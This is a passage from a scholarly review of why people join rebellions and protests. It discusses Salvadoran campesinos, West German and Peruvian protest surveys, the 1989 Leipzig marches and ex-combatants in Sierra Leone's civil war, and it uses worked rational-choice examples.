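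The Hacienda California shows both the appeal of this account and a difficulty with it. In May 1991 a cooperative of tenants seized the estate. Members blocked the entrance when a commercial farmer came to take possession, and again two days later when he returned with the National Guard. A few months later they took over the owners' salt flats. One member said it had seemed unjust that the owners still collected rent after so many people had died, "so we made some new rules". But the tenants had been paying that rent, so they had a material reason to seize the estate as well as a reason to take pride in doing so.

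Wood's formal model of these choices divides campesinos into two groups. Some would take part whatever anyone else did, while the rest faced an assurance game. Suppose the danger of joining counts as a loss of 10 when few others join and 4 when many do. One villager values defiance at 12. Another values a successful land occupation at 15, and the occupation has a 20% chance of success with few people and 80% with many.

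| Gain from joining | Few others join | Many others join |
|---|---|---|
| Villager who values defiance | 2 | 8 |
| Villager who values success | −7 | 8 |

The defiant villager joins either way. If enough defiant villagers join, the other villager will too. Like the moralists in Chong's account of the American civil rights movement, defiant villagers may solve the first-mover problem. But Chong thought later participants cared about their reputations, whereas Wood emphasises pride.

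Wood calls these feelings "emotional in-process benefits", meaning emotional consequences of an action that only participants experience. They therefore work like selective incentives that nobody hands out, so critics could object that any motive can be relabelled a reward. But Wood limits one of them, pride in agency, in a way that researchers could test. It should be strong among people long treated as inferior and weak among, for example, middle-class environmentalists, who take their ability to act for granted.

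Wood's account is close to Albert Hirschman's idea that the effort of a struggle can itself be a benefit. She cites his 1982 work for the related suggestion that people excluded from power may want to take part in making history. Suppose a villager's share of a land occupation is worth 200 whether or not they help, and the effort of helping normally subtracts 10. The free rider gets 200 and the helper 190. If the villager instead values the effort itself at 15, the helper gets 215, which is 15 more than the free rider.

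The mapmakers who gave up two days' work seem to fit Hirschman's idea. It is harder to apply to someone carrying supplies past soldiers, since a person can enjoy the struggle and still dread being killed. The idea also works only if people differ greatly, since otherwise the two-thirds who stayed out would have wanted to join too.

### Can people say why they rebelled?

Wood conducted many of her interviews in 1992, when supporters were looking back on a war in which they had won land and political rights. By then, people who had joined out of envy, or because a neighbour pressed them, could have come to remember their reason as dignity. She could not interview the dead, who might have given different reasons. In their conclusion to *Passionate Politics*, the sociologists Polletta and Amenta warn that former activists may exaggerate their feelings or adjust them to what seems respectable,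 and that few will admit to hatred, envy or boredom.

Wood replies that she conducted many of the Tenancingo interviews between 1987 and 1991, before the war ended. This is a good answer for people who were still taking risks at the time, but a weaker one for their original decision to join, which some had made years earlier.

She also points to a 1991 survey of contested areas. Among campesinos occupying land, 69% said one should "almost never" trust the army, compared with 19% of farmers who owned land. This confirms that the occupiers held rebellious views, but they may have acquired them by occupying land and facing the soldiers sent to remove them. The comparison is also with owners, who had less reason to rebel in the first place.

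Wood's remaining reply is that her explanation, unlike the conventional ones, fits the facts of the mobilisation. This is a reasonable argument against material rewards as the motive, but it does less to show which moral or emotional motive people had instead, or to rule out pressure from other activists.

The emotions may also have come after participation. Wood acknowledges that she cannot tell whether people expected pleasure in agency before they first took part or discovered it afterwards. If they discovered it afterwards, this pleasure explains why they continued but not why they started. Courage may also develop through participation. Goodwin and Pfaff, in their chapter of the same book, quote an American civil rights activist who said that in the movement "you just lose some of your fear".

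The timing is clearer for defiance, because the state's killings came before much of the support for the guerrillas. But many residents had lost relatives or friends, and those who didn't help the guerrillas may have been just as outraged as those who did. Wood's interviews with non-supporters were more limited, which makes it hard to know.

Polletta and Amenta recommend using diaries, minutes and other records from the time. Kane, another contributor to the book, used newspaper reports of speeches from the Irish tenant farmers' campaign against their landlords. In March 1881, after Britain had introduced repressive measures, a priest asked farmers whether they would "cower beneath the threat of coercion" while Europe was watching. The speech was reported too soon for anyone's memory to have embellished it, but it shows only what the priest wanted his audience to feel.

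### Fear and anger in the Arab uprisings

In Wood's account, participants gain pride. Pearlman (2013), in *Emotions and the Microfoundations of the Arab Uprisings*, gives emotions a different role, arguing that they change how people judge risk and how much they care about safety compared with dignity. Fear, sadness and shame make people pessimistic and cautious, while anger, joy and pride make them more optimistic, readier to take risks and more confident that they can affect events. She illustrates the argument with Tunisia and Egypt, where mass protests brought down presidents in 2011, and Algeria, where there was no comparable uprising.

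This kind of emotion could matter even to someone who wants only a private reward. In the worked example of Tullock's model, joining is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the chance of victory is above about 30%. If anger raises a person's estimate past that point, joining becomes worthwhile to them even though the rewards haven't changed.

Stobart (2025), writing about the protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square, describes growing agreement among researchers that emotion and reasoning are inseparable. This makes it harder to show that an emotion caused someone to protest, because deciding to march may itself make people angrier or less afraid.

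An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the emotion first. In 2019 the political scientist Lauren Young published one with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. She randomly assigned them to an exercise that caused mild fear or to a neutral one. The frightened group were much less willing to dissent, both in hypothetical situations and in what they did during the study. They also became more pessimistic and more averse to risk, as Pearlman's account predicts.

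Young did not test whether anger or pride has the opposite effect, so her results support only half of Pearlman's argument. They do suggest that some of the Salvadorans who stayed out, whom Wood counts as free riders, may have wanted to help but been too frightened. A young woman from the hamlet of La Peña told Wood that in 1982 and 1983 there were two or three bodies at the road junction every day.

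## New York, Hamburg and Peru: belief in one's own influence

Wood let Salvadoran villagers explain their reasons in their own words. In the 1980s, the political scientists Edward Muller and Steven Finkel and the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp used surveys to ask people directly about the separate terms of a calculation like Tullock's, including how dissatisfied they were with the government, what they stood to lose by protesting and how much influence they thought they had. The answers suggested that some people act for the public good because they believe their own contribution makes a real difference.

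### Private rewards or the public good?

In *Rational Choice and Rebellious Collective Action*, Muller and Opp (1986) used surveys from New York City and Hamburg to test the theory that people rebel for private rewards. They reasoned that these rewards would have to be psychological, since an average citizen can't expect much money from a rebellion. The surveys did not support the prediction that people who expected more of these rewards would be more rebellious. They did support Muller and Opp's alternative, that people rebel partly because they value the public goods that rebellion might bring.

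Among German opponents of nuclear power, people who expected worse consequences from protesting were also readier to protest. This result puzzled other researchers and became known as the martyr effect. Hirschman's idea that struggle is its own reward could explain it. Another possible explanation is that people who have already decided to protest may then think harder about the police.

The way researchers measured participation left both explanations possible. Finkel and Muller (1998) explain in *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action* that such surveys relied on what people had already done, what they said they were willing to do, or a score combining the two. None of these measures shows whether a belief came before the protest it is supposed to explain.

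### Overestimating one's influence

In *Personal Influence, Collective Rationality, and Mass Political Action*, Finkel, Muller and Opp (1989) proposed two explanations for why a public good would move individuals to protest without private rewards. One, the personal influence model, replaces people's real chance of being decisive with the chance they believe they have, which is one form of personal efficacy. The model multiplies this believed chance by the value of the public good, so a large enough overestimate makes joining worthwhile.

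The ordinary citizen in Tullock's calculation values the public good at 100,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive. The table compares a legal march, which takes an afternoon the citizen values at 50, with a revolt that has a 20% chance of success and offers no private reward.

| How much the person thinks joining raises the chance of success | Expected gain from the march | Expected gain from the revolt |
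|---|---|---|
| One in a million (the true figure) | −49.90 | −17,000 |
| One in a thousand | 50 | −16,880 |
| One in five | 19,950 | 7,000 |

Someone who believes they have a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome should go on the march. To join the revolt, they would have to believe that joining raises its chance of success by at least 14 percentage points, about 140,000 times the true figure. Ordinary overconfidence could therefore explain why people join a legal march, but it is a much less plausible explanation for why they would face an army.

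In the project's West German questionnaire, respondents rated how much influence they personally could have through each of five activities, including collecting signatures, joining a citizens' committee and seizing a building. The scale ran from 1 for no influence to 5 for great influence. Respondents also said whether they agreed with two general statements, one of which was that getting involved in politics was pointless because they would have no influence. The surveys had no questions about probabilities.

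These answers rank respondents by how influential they felt, but they don't measure how much people overestimated their influence. A respondent who chose 3 may have meant only that they would add something to a joint effort, not that they would decide the result, and that could well be true. But adding something to an effort that would have succeeded anyway does not bring the person any more of the public good, so by Tullock's reasoning it is no reason to join.

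### When everyone must do their part

The second answer is the collective rationality model. In this model, people believe that a group succeeds only if all its members do their part, and they treat this as a reason to do theirs. The questionnaire measured this belief with two statements, one that every member is "necessary for the success of a political group, no matter how large", and one that "everyone must contribute a small part" for the group to have a reasonable chance.

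A person can hold either belief without the other. For example, a well-connected lawyer may feel personally influential while thinking that the movement could easily manage without most of its members, and a factory worker who feels powerless alone may still think that nobody should be excused from taking part.

If members of a large group literally believe that everyone is necessary, they have little reason to act, because somebody will almost certainly fail to turn up, as with the families repairing Popkin's dyke. The belief makes more sense as a rule of conduct for people who ask what would happen if everybody stayed at home.

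Courtois and colleagues describe a similar idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who distinguished two ways of trying to do the most good for everyone. An act-utilitarian takes other people's behaviour as given, and so stays at home when the cause will win or lose regardless. A rule-utilitarian chooses the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it, and therefore joins. Economists who applied rule-utilitarian reasoning to turnout in Texas referendums got mixed results.

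Finkel and colleagues tested both models in West Germany, using a national sample and samples from two communities where protest was common. Personal influence helped explain both legal and illegal protest, but collective rationality helped explain only legal protest. One possible reason is that people who believe everyone should contribute "a small part" may feel that signing a petition is their share, but that risking arrest by occupying a building is more than that.

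### Discontent in Peru

Protesting was fairly safe in West Germany but much more dangerous in Peru, where the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, had been fighting the state since 1980. For *Discontent and the Expected Utility of Rebellion*, Muller, Dietz and Finkel (1991) surveyed a national sample of Peruvians and a sample of students at a university known for protest. They wanted to know whether political discontent is enough to make people rebellious or matters only when people also expect rebellion to work.

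They found that discontent mattered when they weighted it by people's expectations that the action would succeed and that their own participation was important. They found no evidence that it had an effect of its own. Two Peruvians could be equally angry with their government, but the one who saw no prospect of success, or no role for themselves, would be less inclined to rebel. Social and moral rewards and penalties also mattered, though less.

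Tullock was therefore partly right that misery does not predict revolt, but on this evidence he was wrong to conclude that would-be rebels ignore the public good. They seem to consider it if they think they can help bring it about.

But Muller and colleagues measured people's potential for rebellion, which is weaker evidence than rebellion itself. A student can tell an interviewer that a risky action is worthwhile and then not take part. The earlier arithmetic suggests that belief in one's influence should explain less as the danger grows. The Peruvian results cast doubt on this, but a proper test would require knowing what the same people did afterwards.

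Later versions of the theory, which Finkel and Muller call the collective interest model, multiply discontent by the group's chance of success and by the person's own influence. If any of these is zero, the person has no reason to join. The model therefore explains why people don't join a lost cause, but it differs from the standard theory when success is certain. In one of the three situations that Courtois and colleagues use to explain the paradox, the revolt is certain to win and doesn't need another rebel. In the collective interest model, a better chance of success always makes people more willing to join, provided they still believe they have influence.

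### Can a mistaken belief be rational?

The political theorist George Klosko objected that Muller and Opp's model was not a rational-choice explanation. Muller and Opp replied in the same exchange, *Rebellious Collective Action Revisited* (Klosko, Muller and Opp, 1987), by clarifying the theory and elaborating its assumptions. Much of the dispute, which continued for years, was about whether a theory of rational choice may rely on a false belief about one's own influence.

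Finkel and Muller defended the model by arguing that people act rationally if they choose the best means to their ends given what they believe, even if their information is poor. For example, it is sensible for a traveller to run for a train that has already left if they think it is still there. Finkel and Muller also argued that people's belief in their own influence may be correct. People with more education, income and skill tend to feel more influential, and they may really have more influence.

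The first argument does little more than classify the belief as a rational basis for action. It does not explain why people hold the belief, so the puzzle becomes why so many people misjudge their importance. The second argument is too weak to close the gap. If an educated citizen is ten times as influential as the person in the table, the true figure rises to one in 100,000 and the expected benefit of joining rises from 0.10 to 1.

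Another defence requires no false belief. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that even a tiny chance of affecting the outcome matters if enough is at stake for everyone. If a million people would each gain 100,000, a one-in-a-million chance of securing that gain for all of them is worth 100,000, far more than the 17,000 that the citizen in the table would lose by joining the revolt. Tullock thought only about 5% of people were altruistic enough to reason like this. Courtois and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that 5% is too few to start a mass movement.

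The surveys may have measured some of this altruism. In West Germany, the measure of discontent covered unemployment, the gap between rich and poor, pollution, nuclear power and missiles. A respondent with a secure job could be very concerned about unemployment for other people's sake. Respondents were not asked whose benefit they had in mind, so their answers cannot distinguish someone who overestimates their influence on their own life from someone who correctly sees a small chance of helping millions.

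Another objection to collective rationality is that it is a moral duty under another name. "Everyone must contribute" can mean that a group needs everyone's contribution to succeed, or that fairness requires it. The researchers tried to separate the two by also asking whether dissatisfied citizens have a duty to do something about government policy. *How Does Postcommunist Transformation Affect Political Protest?* (2006), based on repeated interviews with 226 people in Leipzig, likewise treats a felt obligation to take part as a separate cause from perceived influence. If people take part out of duty, the free-rider problem does not arise for them, because they are not joining in order to affect the result.

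### Which came first?

Protesters may also come to believe in their influence because they have protested. The political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro suggested in 1994 that such beliefs belong to an "ideology of activism", which people inclined to protest adopt for other reasons. A single survey cannot rule this out.

Finkel and Muller therefore used a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once. Interviewers spoke to 714 West German adults around the end of 1987 and to 377 of them again about two years later. Each time, respondents said which of 13 activities they had taken part in over the previous two years. The activities ranged from signing petitions and wearing badges to seizing buildings and confronting the police. At the second interview, 44% reported none.

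People's discontent at the first interview, and their beliefs about the group's chance of success and their own influence, predicted how much they protested over the next two years, even after Finkel and Muller controlled for earlier protest and expected costs. Belief that everyone must contribute did not predict later protest. This is a serious problem for the collective rationality model, because most of the activities people reported were probably legal, and the model had done well at explaining legal protest.

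The private rewards did worse. The interviewers had asked about seven, including money, the approval of friends, enjoyment and the satisfaction of standing up for one's beliefs. Only belonging to groups that encouraged protest predicted who would protest later, which fits the role of organisations in Freedom Summer. For some of the measures, Finkel and Muller report effects in both directions:

| Measure | Did it predict later protest? | Did earlier protest increase it? |
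|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's own influence | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that the group can succeed | Yes | Yes |
| Belonging to groups that encourage protest | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction of standing up for one's beliefs | No | Yes |
| Enjoyment | No | Yes |

People who had protested were more likely to say later that protest was enjoyable or made them feel good, but saying so did not make them more likely to protest again. Finkel and Muller concluded that these rewards are mostly rationalisations. This challenges Silver's idea of psychic income, as well as any research that relies on protesters' own accounts of why they joined. The martyr effect also disappeared in the panel, where people who expected worse personal consequences from protesting went on to protest less.

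The beliefs that predicted protest, together with earlier protest and expected costs, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in protest between people. The scale also counted wearing a badge the same as fighting the police, because too few people had done anything dangerous to analyze those acts separately. The study is therefore good evidence about political activity in a democracy but much weaker evidence about revolt.

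A panel study also cannot exclude every hidden cause. A confident, sociable person might both feel influential and go to more demonstrations, without the feeling causing the protest. Allowing for earlier protest partly solves this problem, since such a person would probably have protested before. *Political Protest and Personality Traits* (2011) proposes that traits such as extraversion work partly by changing people's beliefs about their influence. In that case the belief would still cause protest, but campaigners might find it hard to change.

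Random assignment is a better test of whether protest changes beliefs. The Hong Kong experiment found little change in students' political beliefs. But one peaceful march may be too little to change anyone's sense of their own influence, and the West Germans had chosen to protest without being paid.

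## Leipzig, 1989: mass protest without private rewards

The West Germans Opp had asked about their sense of influence usually risked little by protesting. In late 1990 he and two colleagues asked similar questions in Leipzig, an East German city where crowds had defied a communist dictatorship the year before. No organisation paid those crowds or could offer them posts in a new government, so most of the private rewards that Olson and Tullock relied on were missing.

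### From peace prayers to mass marches

East Germans knew that protest could be dangerous. In June 1953 half a million of them joined a revolt that the authorities violently suppressed. Lohmann (1997) writes in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989. In May of that year opposition activists discovered that the government had falsified local election results. East Germans were also leaving illegally for the West in large numbers. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* ranks this exodus with the demonstrations as a key cause of the regime's fall.

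A small congregation had met at Leipzig's St Nicholas Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. About 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989 with banners calling for "An open country with free people", according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). Three weeks later the crowds began to march through the city centre after prayers, and did so on thirteen Mondays in a row.

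| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| 4 September | About 1,200 |
| 25 September | At least 5,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 by the usual account, probably well over 100,000 |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 |

The turning point was 9 October. Tallisová Dražanová's *Wie es in Leipzig begann* describes soldiers and heavily armed police filling the city centre that day, and rumours that hospitals were preparing emergency beds and stocks of blood. The police did not attack, and the crowd stayed peaceful. Protests then grew in Leipzig and elsewhere. The Berlin Wall fell a few days after the 6 November march. East Germans voted in free elections in March 1990, and their state ceased to exist that October.

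### How many people marched on 9 October?

The figure of 70,000 demonstrators appears in histories, museums and encyclopaedias, but it began as a guess. Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, traces it to four opposition members in a parish office who were getting calls from journalists asking for a number. One suggested 50,000 and another 90,000, so they settled on the middle. They kept making estimates in later weeks, and their contact in Berlin would tell them that there must be more people than the Monday before.

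Opp first doubted the figure of 70,000 because 320 of the 1,225 respondents to his own survey, or 26%, said they had marched that day. Even if all 70,000 marchers had lived in Leipzig, they would have made up only 16% of residents aged 15 or over. He and a colleague then used photographs and participants' recollections to measure the area the crowd had covered, 41,500 square metres. At three or four people per square metre, that area held between 124,500 and 166,000 people.

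Respondents might have falsely claimed they took part in a famous event. To discourage this, the researchers had them answer the questions about protest on paper and seal the answers in an envelope. About the right number of respondents also said they had been SED members, although admitting this was embarrassing by then. The crowd's density is less certain, because people photograph the thickest part of a crowd. But 70,000 would be correct only if the average was below two people per square metre. The survey also suggests a larger crowd, since 26% of residents aged 15 or over is about 115,000 people, not counting anyone who travelled in from outside.

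The correction makes the protest harder to explain. Opp cites Steven Pfaff's finding that even a turnout of 70,000 would be the highest participation rate of any urban rebellion on record. If the corrected figure is right, about a quarter of the city protested on a night when many people thought the troops might shoot.

### What the survey found

Opp, Voss and Gern, in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, based their explanation on interviews with a representative sample of 1,300 residents. They also questioned 209 members of opposition groups and 19 other citizens. Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, report the main results:

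- Political discontent had a major effect on participation when they weighted it by how much influence people thought they had. None of the other incentives they measured did.
- Expecting repression made no difference.
- Opposition groups could not change the incentives of the wider population, and even their own members had only weak incentives to march.
- Incentives to take part were concentrated among friends, whereas SED members mostly had incentives to stay away.

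The first result matches what Muller and colleagues found in Peru. The second is a problem for Tullock, whose calculation makes punishment one of the largest deterrents to joining. Perhaps fear kept some people at home while anger at the threat of violence brought out others, and the two effects cancelled out. A simpler possibility is that people misremembered their fear, because by the time the interviewers came, everyone knew that the police had not fired. One protester quoted in Dale's *Who were ‘the people’?* recalled walking into the crowd alone, shouting "We are the people!" and feeling no fear at the sight of the police. That may be accurate, or the peaceful outcome may have changed how the protester remembered it.

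The result about friends agrees with McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, and it is just as unclear here whether friends provided pressure or only company. If they did provide pressure, no organisation supplied it.

### How a crowd can form without an organiser

Opp and Gern argue that a hundred thousand people could gather in Leipzig without arranging it among themselves, because everyone knew that critics of the government met at St Nicholas Church on Mondays. The prayers there ran from five to six o'clock, and the large square then called Karl-Marx-Platz was close by. A discontented person could go to the square at six and expect to find others. The fixed time and place thus solved an assurance game without anyone having to issue invitations. A secret police general complained that the prayers "don't need to be organized any longer".

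People who knew where to go still did not know how many others would turn up, and for many of them the turnout decided whether protesting was safe. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a way to analyse such decisions. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person, who then joins too.

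The example from Tullock's model shows how a threshold might arise. With no private reward and a 20% chance of victory, joining meant 17,500 in expected harm and only 500 in excitement. Suppose the crowd grows so large that each member's risk from the police falls to a hundredth of what it was. The expected harm drops to 175, and joining now brings a net gain of 325. The person still ignores the public good, but the small excitement of taking part is now enough to make joining worthwhile.

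Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window without waiting for anyone. That brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the two of them bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second. The riot ends with one rioter, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

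Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that when individuals act a little randomly, the outcome is less sensitive to small changes in the group. If someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins when only one person has, the gap in thresholds no longer stops everyone else. Weekly marches also give a protest that stalls one Monday another chance the next.

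Opp objected that threshold models explain how a protest grows only after an earlier one has succeeded. *Revolutio ex nihilo?* (Kloss 2005) reports his reasoning and also gives the estimate for 25 September. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to combine the two accounts. The known time and place can explain how the first few thousand people found one another, and thresholds can explain how their number multiplied.

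### Why nobody saw it coming

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, asked why observers so rarely notice that a population is close to revolt. He answered that people hide what they think, which he called preference falsification. Someone who publicly praises a government they dislike avoids trouble but feels dishonest. As the opposition gains open supporters, siding with it becomes less risky, and at some point the person stops pretending.

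Like Tullock, Kuran assumed that people disregard their own effect on the outcome. But in Tullock's model people change sides as soon as they would benefit from it, while in Kuran's those who sincerely prefer the old regime hold out longer, because supporting the revolution would mean lying about their preferences. Kuran thought this explained why some of the shah's supporters in Iran stayed loyal after his fall, at great risk to themselves.

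Two of Kuran's examples show why such revolts come as a surprise. In the first, the opposition grows only if people expect more than half of society to support it openly, and even then it stops at 80%. In the second, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, for instance with money from abroad. People now need to expect only 20% of society to support it openly for it to grow, and it then wins over everyone. In both examples, the government has unanimous public support until something sets off the change, so an observer cannot tell the secure regime from the fragile one.

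After a revolt, people openly voice grievances they used to hide, and historians can use these to explain why the revolt had to happen. Kuran gives the example of Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote that the French Revolution surprised the world and also that it was inevitable.

Kuran published this theory in April 1989, a few months before the Leipzig marches, so he did not design it to fit them. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied it to eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. Almost any unforeseen revolt would confirm that prediction, so it is a weak test of the theory. A stronger test would use anonymous polls from before a revolt to check whether people already opposed the regime in private. Kurzman's evidence from Iran suggests that some Iranians did not, and that seeing the crowds changed their minds.

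### Turnout as information

In Granovetter's model, a large crowd makes protest more attractive to the next person. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, argued that it also gives people information about the regime. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which came in five cycles. Each East German knew their own experience of the regime but could not easily find out how typical it was. Turnout made some of this information public, and the regime could not survive once people had it.

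Suppose a resident thinks that discontent is equally likely to be rare or widespread, and that a crowd of more than 50,000 has a 10% chance of forming if it is rare and an 80% chance if it is widespread. After seeing one such crowd, the resident should put the chance that discontent is widespread at 89%. If later crowds are independent evidence, a second raises this to about 98% and a third to nearly 100%. The first crowd moves the estimate by 39 points and the third by about 1.

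Lohmann argues that the marches later dwindled because, once everybody knew how much opposition there was, another march could reveal little more. A simpler explanation is that the marchers had won. Turnout peaked just before the Wall fell, so the extent of opposition became public at almost the same time as the government gave way, and the decline that followed fits both explanations.

Opp's discovery about the 70,000 complicates the theory in another way. People who were not in the square had to rely on news reports that repeated a guess, which was probably far too low. In the following weeks, the men supplying the numbers were under pressure to report an increase. People across the country may have gained an impression of a growing movement that was only loosely related to how many people had marched.

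### The dispute over influence

Information is a public good too. One marcher among 100,000 adds little to what others learn from the crowd, so this doesn't explain why that person would take the risk. Opp and colleagues answered, as in the West German research, that people overestimate their own influence. In her 1997 review of their book, Lohmann replied that participation can be explained without assuming this mistake.

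She imagined ten people who can overthrow a regime if at least three of them join. Success is worth 1 to each person. Each also has a cost of joining, known only to them, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If everyone expects nobody to join, nobody does. But there is another stable pattern, in which each person joins if their cost is below 0.28. That is the chance that exactly two of the other nine will join, so that the tenth person's choice decides the result. On average 2.8 people then join, and the revolt succeeds about 57% of the time, even though nobody has misjudged anything.

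A third pattern has a cutoff of only 0.036. If people overestimate their influence by 10%, the cutoff falls to 0.032, so overestimation goes with less participation. Lohmann concluded that Opp's theory was wrong and that his surveys could not support it. The surveys showed that people felt influential, but her model predicts the same for people who judge their influence correctly.

Lohmann's argument works for ten people but not for Leipzig. Suppose the regime would fall if 100,000 of the city's 440,000 adults and teenagers marched. Even if each of the 440,000 were known to have exactly the probability of marching that made the expected turnout 100,000, the chance that one more person would tip the balance would be about 1 in 700. A quarter of the city would have to consider the danger of that evening less than a seven-hundredth as important as a change of government. Lohmann wrote that turnouts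 of hundreds of thousands are a real challenge to game theory. She was right that Opp's questions could not prove that people overestimated their influence, but accurate beliefs do not explain well why so many marched for their own share of the public good.

Opp replied that the surveys reveal far more about what protesters thought than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and no data. This does not answer Lohmann's most damaging objection, which was about timing. The interviews took place in November and December 1990, after the Wall had fallen and Germany had reunited. Interviewers asked people whether they had thought, a year earlier, that they personally could make a difference. Lohmann called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling" and doubted that anyone would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed.

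Opp argues elsewhere that people remember such an emotional event well. That is plausible for whether they marched, but much less so for what they had believed beforehand about their own importance. Those who marched had more reason than anyone to conclude later that they had mattered, so hindsight may have widened the difference between their answers and other people's instead of raising everyone's equally. The West German panel found such an effect, but it had also measured people's beliefs before they protested. Opp's team interviewed Leipzigers again in 1993, 1996 and 1998, but those interviews cannot show what they had believed in September 1989.

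### Raisins and yeast

New Forum, the best known of the opposition groups, appeared only in September 1989. In *Of 'Raisins' and 'Yeast'*, Dale accepts that such groups did not bring out the crowds of early October. One demonstrator compared them to raisins that sit on top of a risen loaf and exclaim "Look what I have done!" The groups' leading members in Leipzig met on 24 September and arranged to meet next on 22 October, by which time Egon Krenz had replaced Erich Honecker as leader of the ruling party. One prominent dissident told people to stay away from demonstrations. In a separate survey of about two hundred East Germans, 45% had been to at least one demonstration, but only 5.5% belonged to an opposition group.

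Dale thinks that pastors and activists also helped the protests grow. They had spent much of the 1980s turning the Monday prayers into a place where people could criticise the state. Some pastors faced death threats, and activists resisted when the church cancelled the prayers in 1988. In early 1989, people who wanted to emigrate began protesting after the prayers, but activists then helped turn these protests into demonstrations for change at home. Outside Leipzig, political groups organised most protests until October.

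New Forum also gave people a name to rally behind. Its founding appeal had about 100,000 signatures by late October, and 190 people visited one founder's flat in a single day. In Leipzig, crowds chanted for the government to legalise it. One woman who joined in told Dale that she had known very little about the group except that it was against the state.

Kloss makes a similar argument about the falsified elections. East Germans had long assumed that their elections were rigged, but to prove it in May 1989, volunteers had to watch the counting across whole cities. The proof gave people a specific grievance and a legal justification for protesting.

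These objections leave Opp's account of 9 October mostly intact, but they limit the sense in which the protest was "spontaneous". The marchers could coordinate without leaders because a few activists had spent years establishing the meeting place, at some risk to themselves. The first-mover problem therefore still applies to Leipzig, but to the early 1980s rather than 1989. The activists' motives may have resembled those of Chong's moralists or Wood's defiant villagers, but a survey that concentrated on the autumn of 1989 could provide little evidence about those motives.

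### Which theories fit Leipzig

Olson expected a latent group to act only under selective incentives. The residents of Leipzig were an almost pure example of such a group, yet they marched although no organisation could reward them for marching or punish them for staying home. Olson made an exception for large groups made up of small ones, which might cover circles of friends, but he had in mind branches of a national body, and these circles belonged to none. The SED was the only organisation with substantial private incentives to offer, and it used them to keep its members at home.

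The case supports theories in which people are more willing to protest when they expect others to do so (strategic complements), at least from mid-October, when each peaceful march made the next one look safer. The Hong Kong experiment discussed below supports the opposite view. The march of 9 October is harder for these theories to explain, because turnout the week before had been much smaller and the threat of violence was at its most visible. Many people must have been willing to march before they could know it was safe, but the best evidence about their reasons comes from interviews held a year after they had won.

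The protesters' safety in the following weeks also depended on the police and soldiers, who could have attacked on 9 October but did not. In Apolte's revision of Tullock, their choice matters as much as the crowd's, but Opp and his colleagues surveyed only the city's residents.

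## Sierra Leone, 1991–2002: what fighters said about joining

A survey taken the year after Sierra Leone's civil war covered fighters from both sides and people who stayed out. Unlike the Leipzig marchers, whom nobody forced to take part, most of the rebels said they had joined because other rebels abducted them.

The rebel Revolutionary United Front (RUF) invaded eastern Sierra Leone from Liberia in March 1991. It claimed to be fighting a corrupt government, but it became notorious for mutilating civilians and trading in diamonds. The army could not stop it, so villages formed their own militias, many based on traditional hunters' societies. These militias became the Civil Defense Forces (CDF), which fought on the government's side. Two peace agreements failed before the war ended in January 2002.

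### Whom the survey reached

*What the Fighters Say*, by the political scientists Humphreys and Weinstein (2004), reports on interviews with 1,043 ex-combatants in the summer of 2003. The research team counted anyone who had lived or worked with an armed group for at least a month, which could include a captive who only cooked or carried loads. They chose districts at random, giving more weight to those thought to have more ex-combatants. Local chiefs and staff of the disarmament programme then suggested candidates, and the interviewers usually picked among them by lot. In one district, ex-combatants numbered their houses and drew the numbers from a hat.

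The team also interviewed people from the same areas who had stayed out of the war. Humphreys and Weinstein used 184 of them for comparison in their 2008 article *Who Fights?*, which tested three explanations for joining:

- Grievance: people fight because they are poor, or because the political system excludes them.
- Selective incentives: people fight for money, goods or protection that only members receive.
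- Social sanctions: people fight because friends and neighbours would think less of them if they didn't.

### What the two sides said

About 88% of the RUF's former members said the rebels had abducted them. In the CDF, about 70% said they had joined because they supported the group's political goals, though the figure in the 2004 report is 62%. Only 2% of CDF members said anyone had forced them to join.

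Strangers recruited 85% of the RUF's members, who typically knew nobody in the group when they arrived. A friend, relative or community leader recruited 77% of the CDF's members, who often joined units where they already knew people.

RUF members had some reason to say they had been abducted even if they had volunteered. A war crimes court was operating in Sierra Leone during the interviews, and a former rebel who had to live among the RUF's victims would rather be known as a captive than as a volunteer. The answers about strangers support the claim of abduction, but the same former fighters gave them. The same problem arises in Nigeria, where RESOLVE Network (2023) reports that every former member of the jihadist group Boko Haram in its study described being coerced into joining, including one whose relative had held him at gunpoint.

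Both sides made material promises too. The RUF mostly offered jobs, money and food, and 17% of its members mentioned a promise of education. The CDF offered jobs, money and protection for recruits' families. Neither side often promised diamonds, and captured valuables usually went up the chain of command. Nearly a quarter of RUF members said they had received a wife or husband after a military operation, so the group's rewards included the sexual exploitation of others.

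### Poor people on both sides

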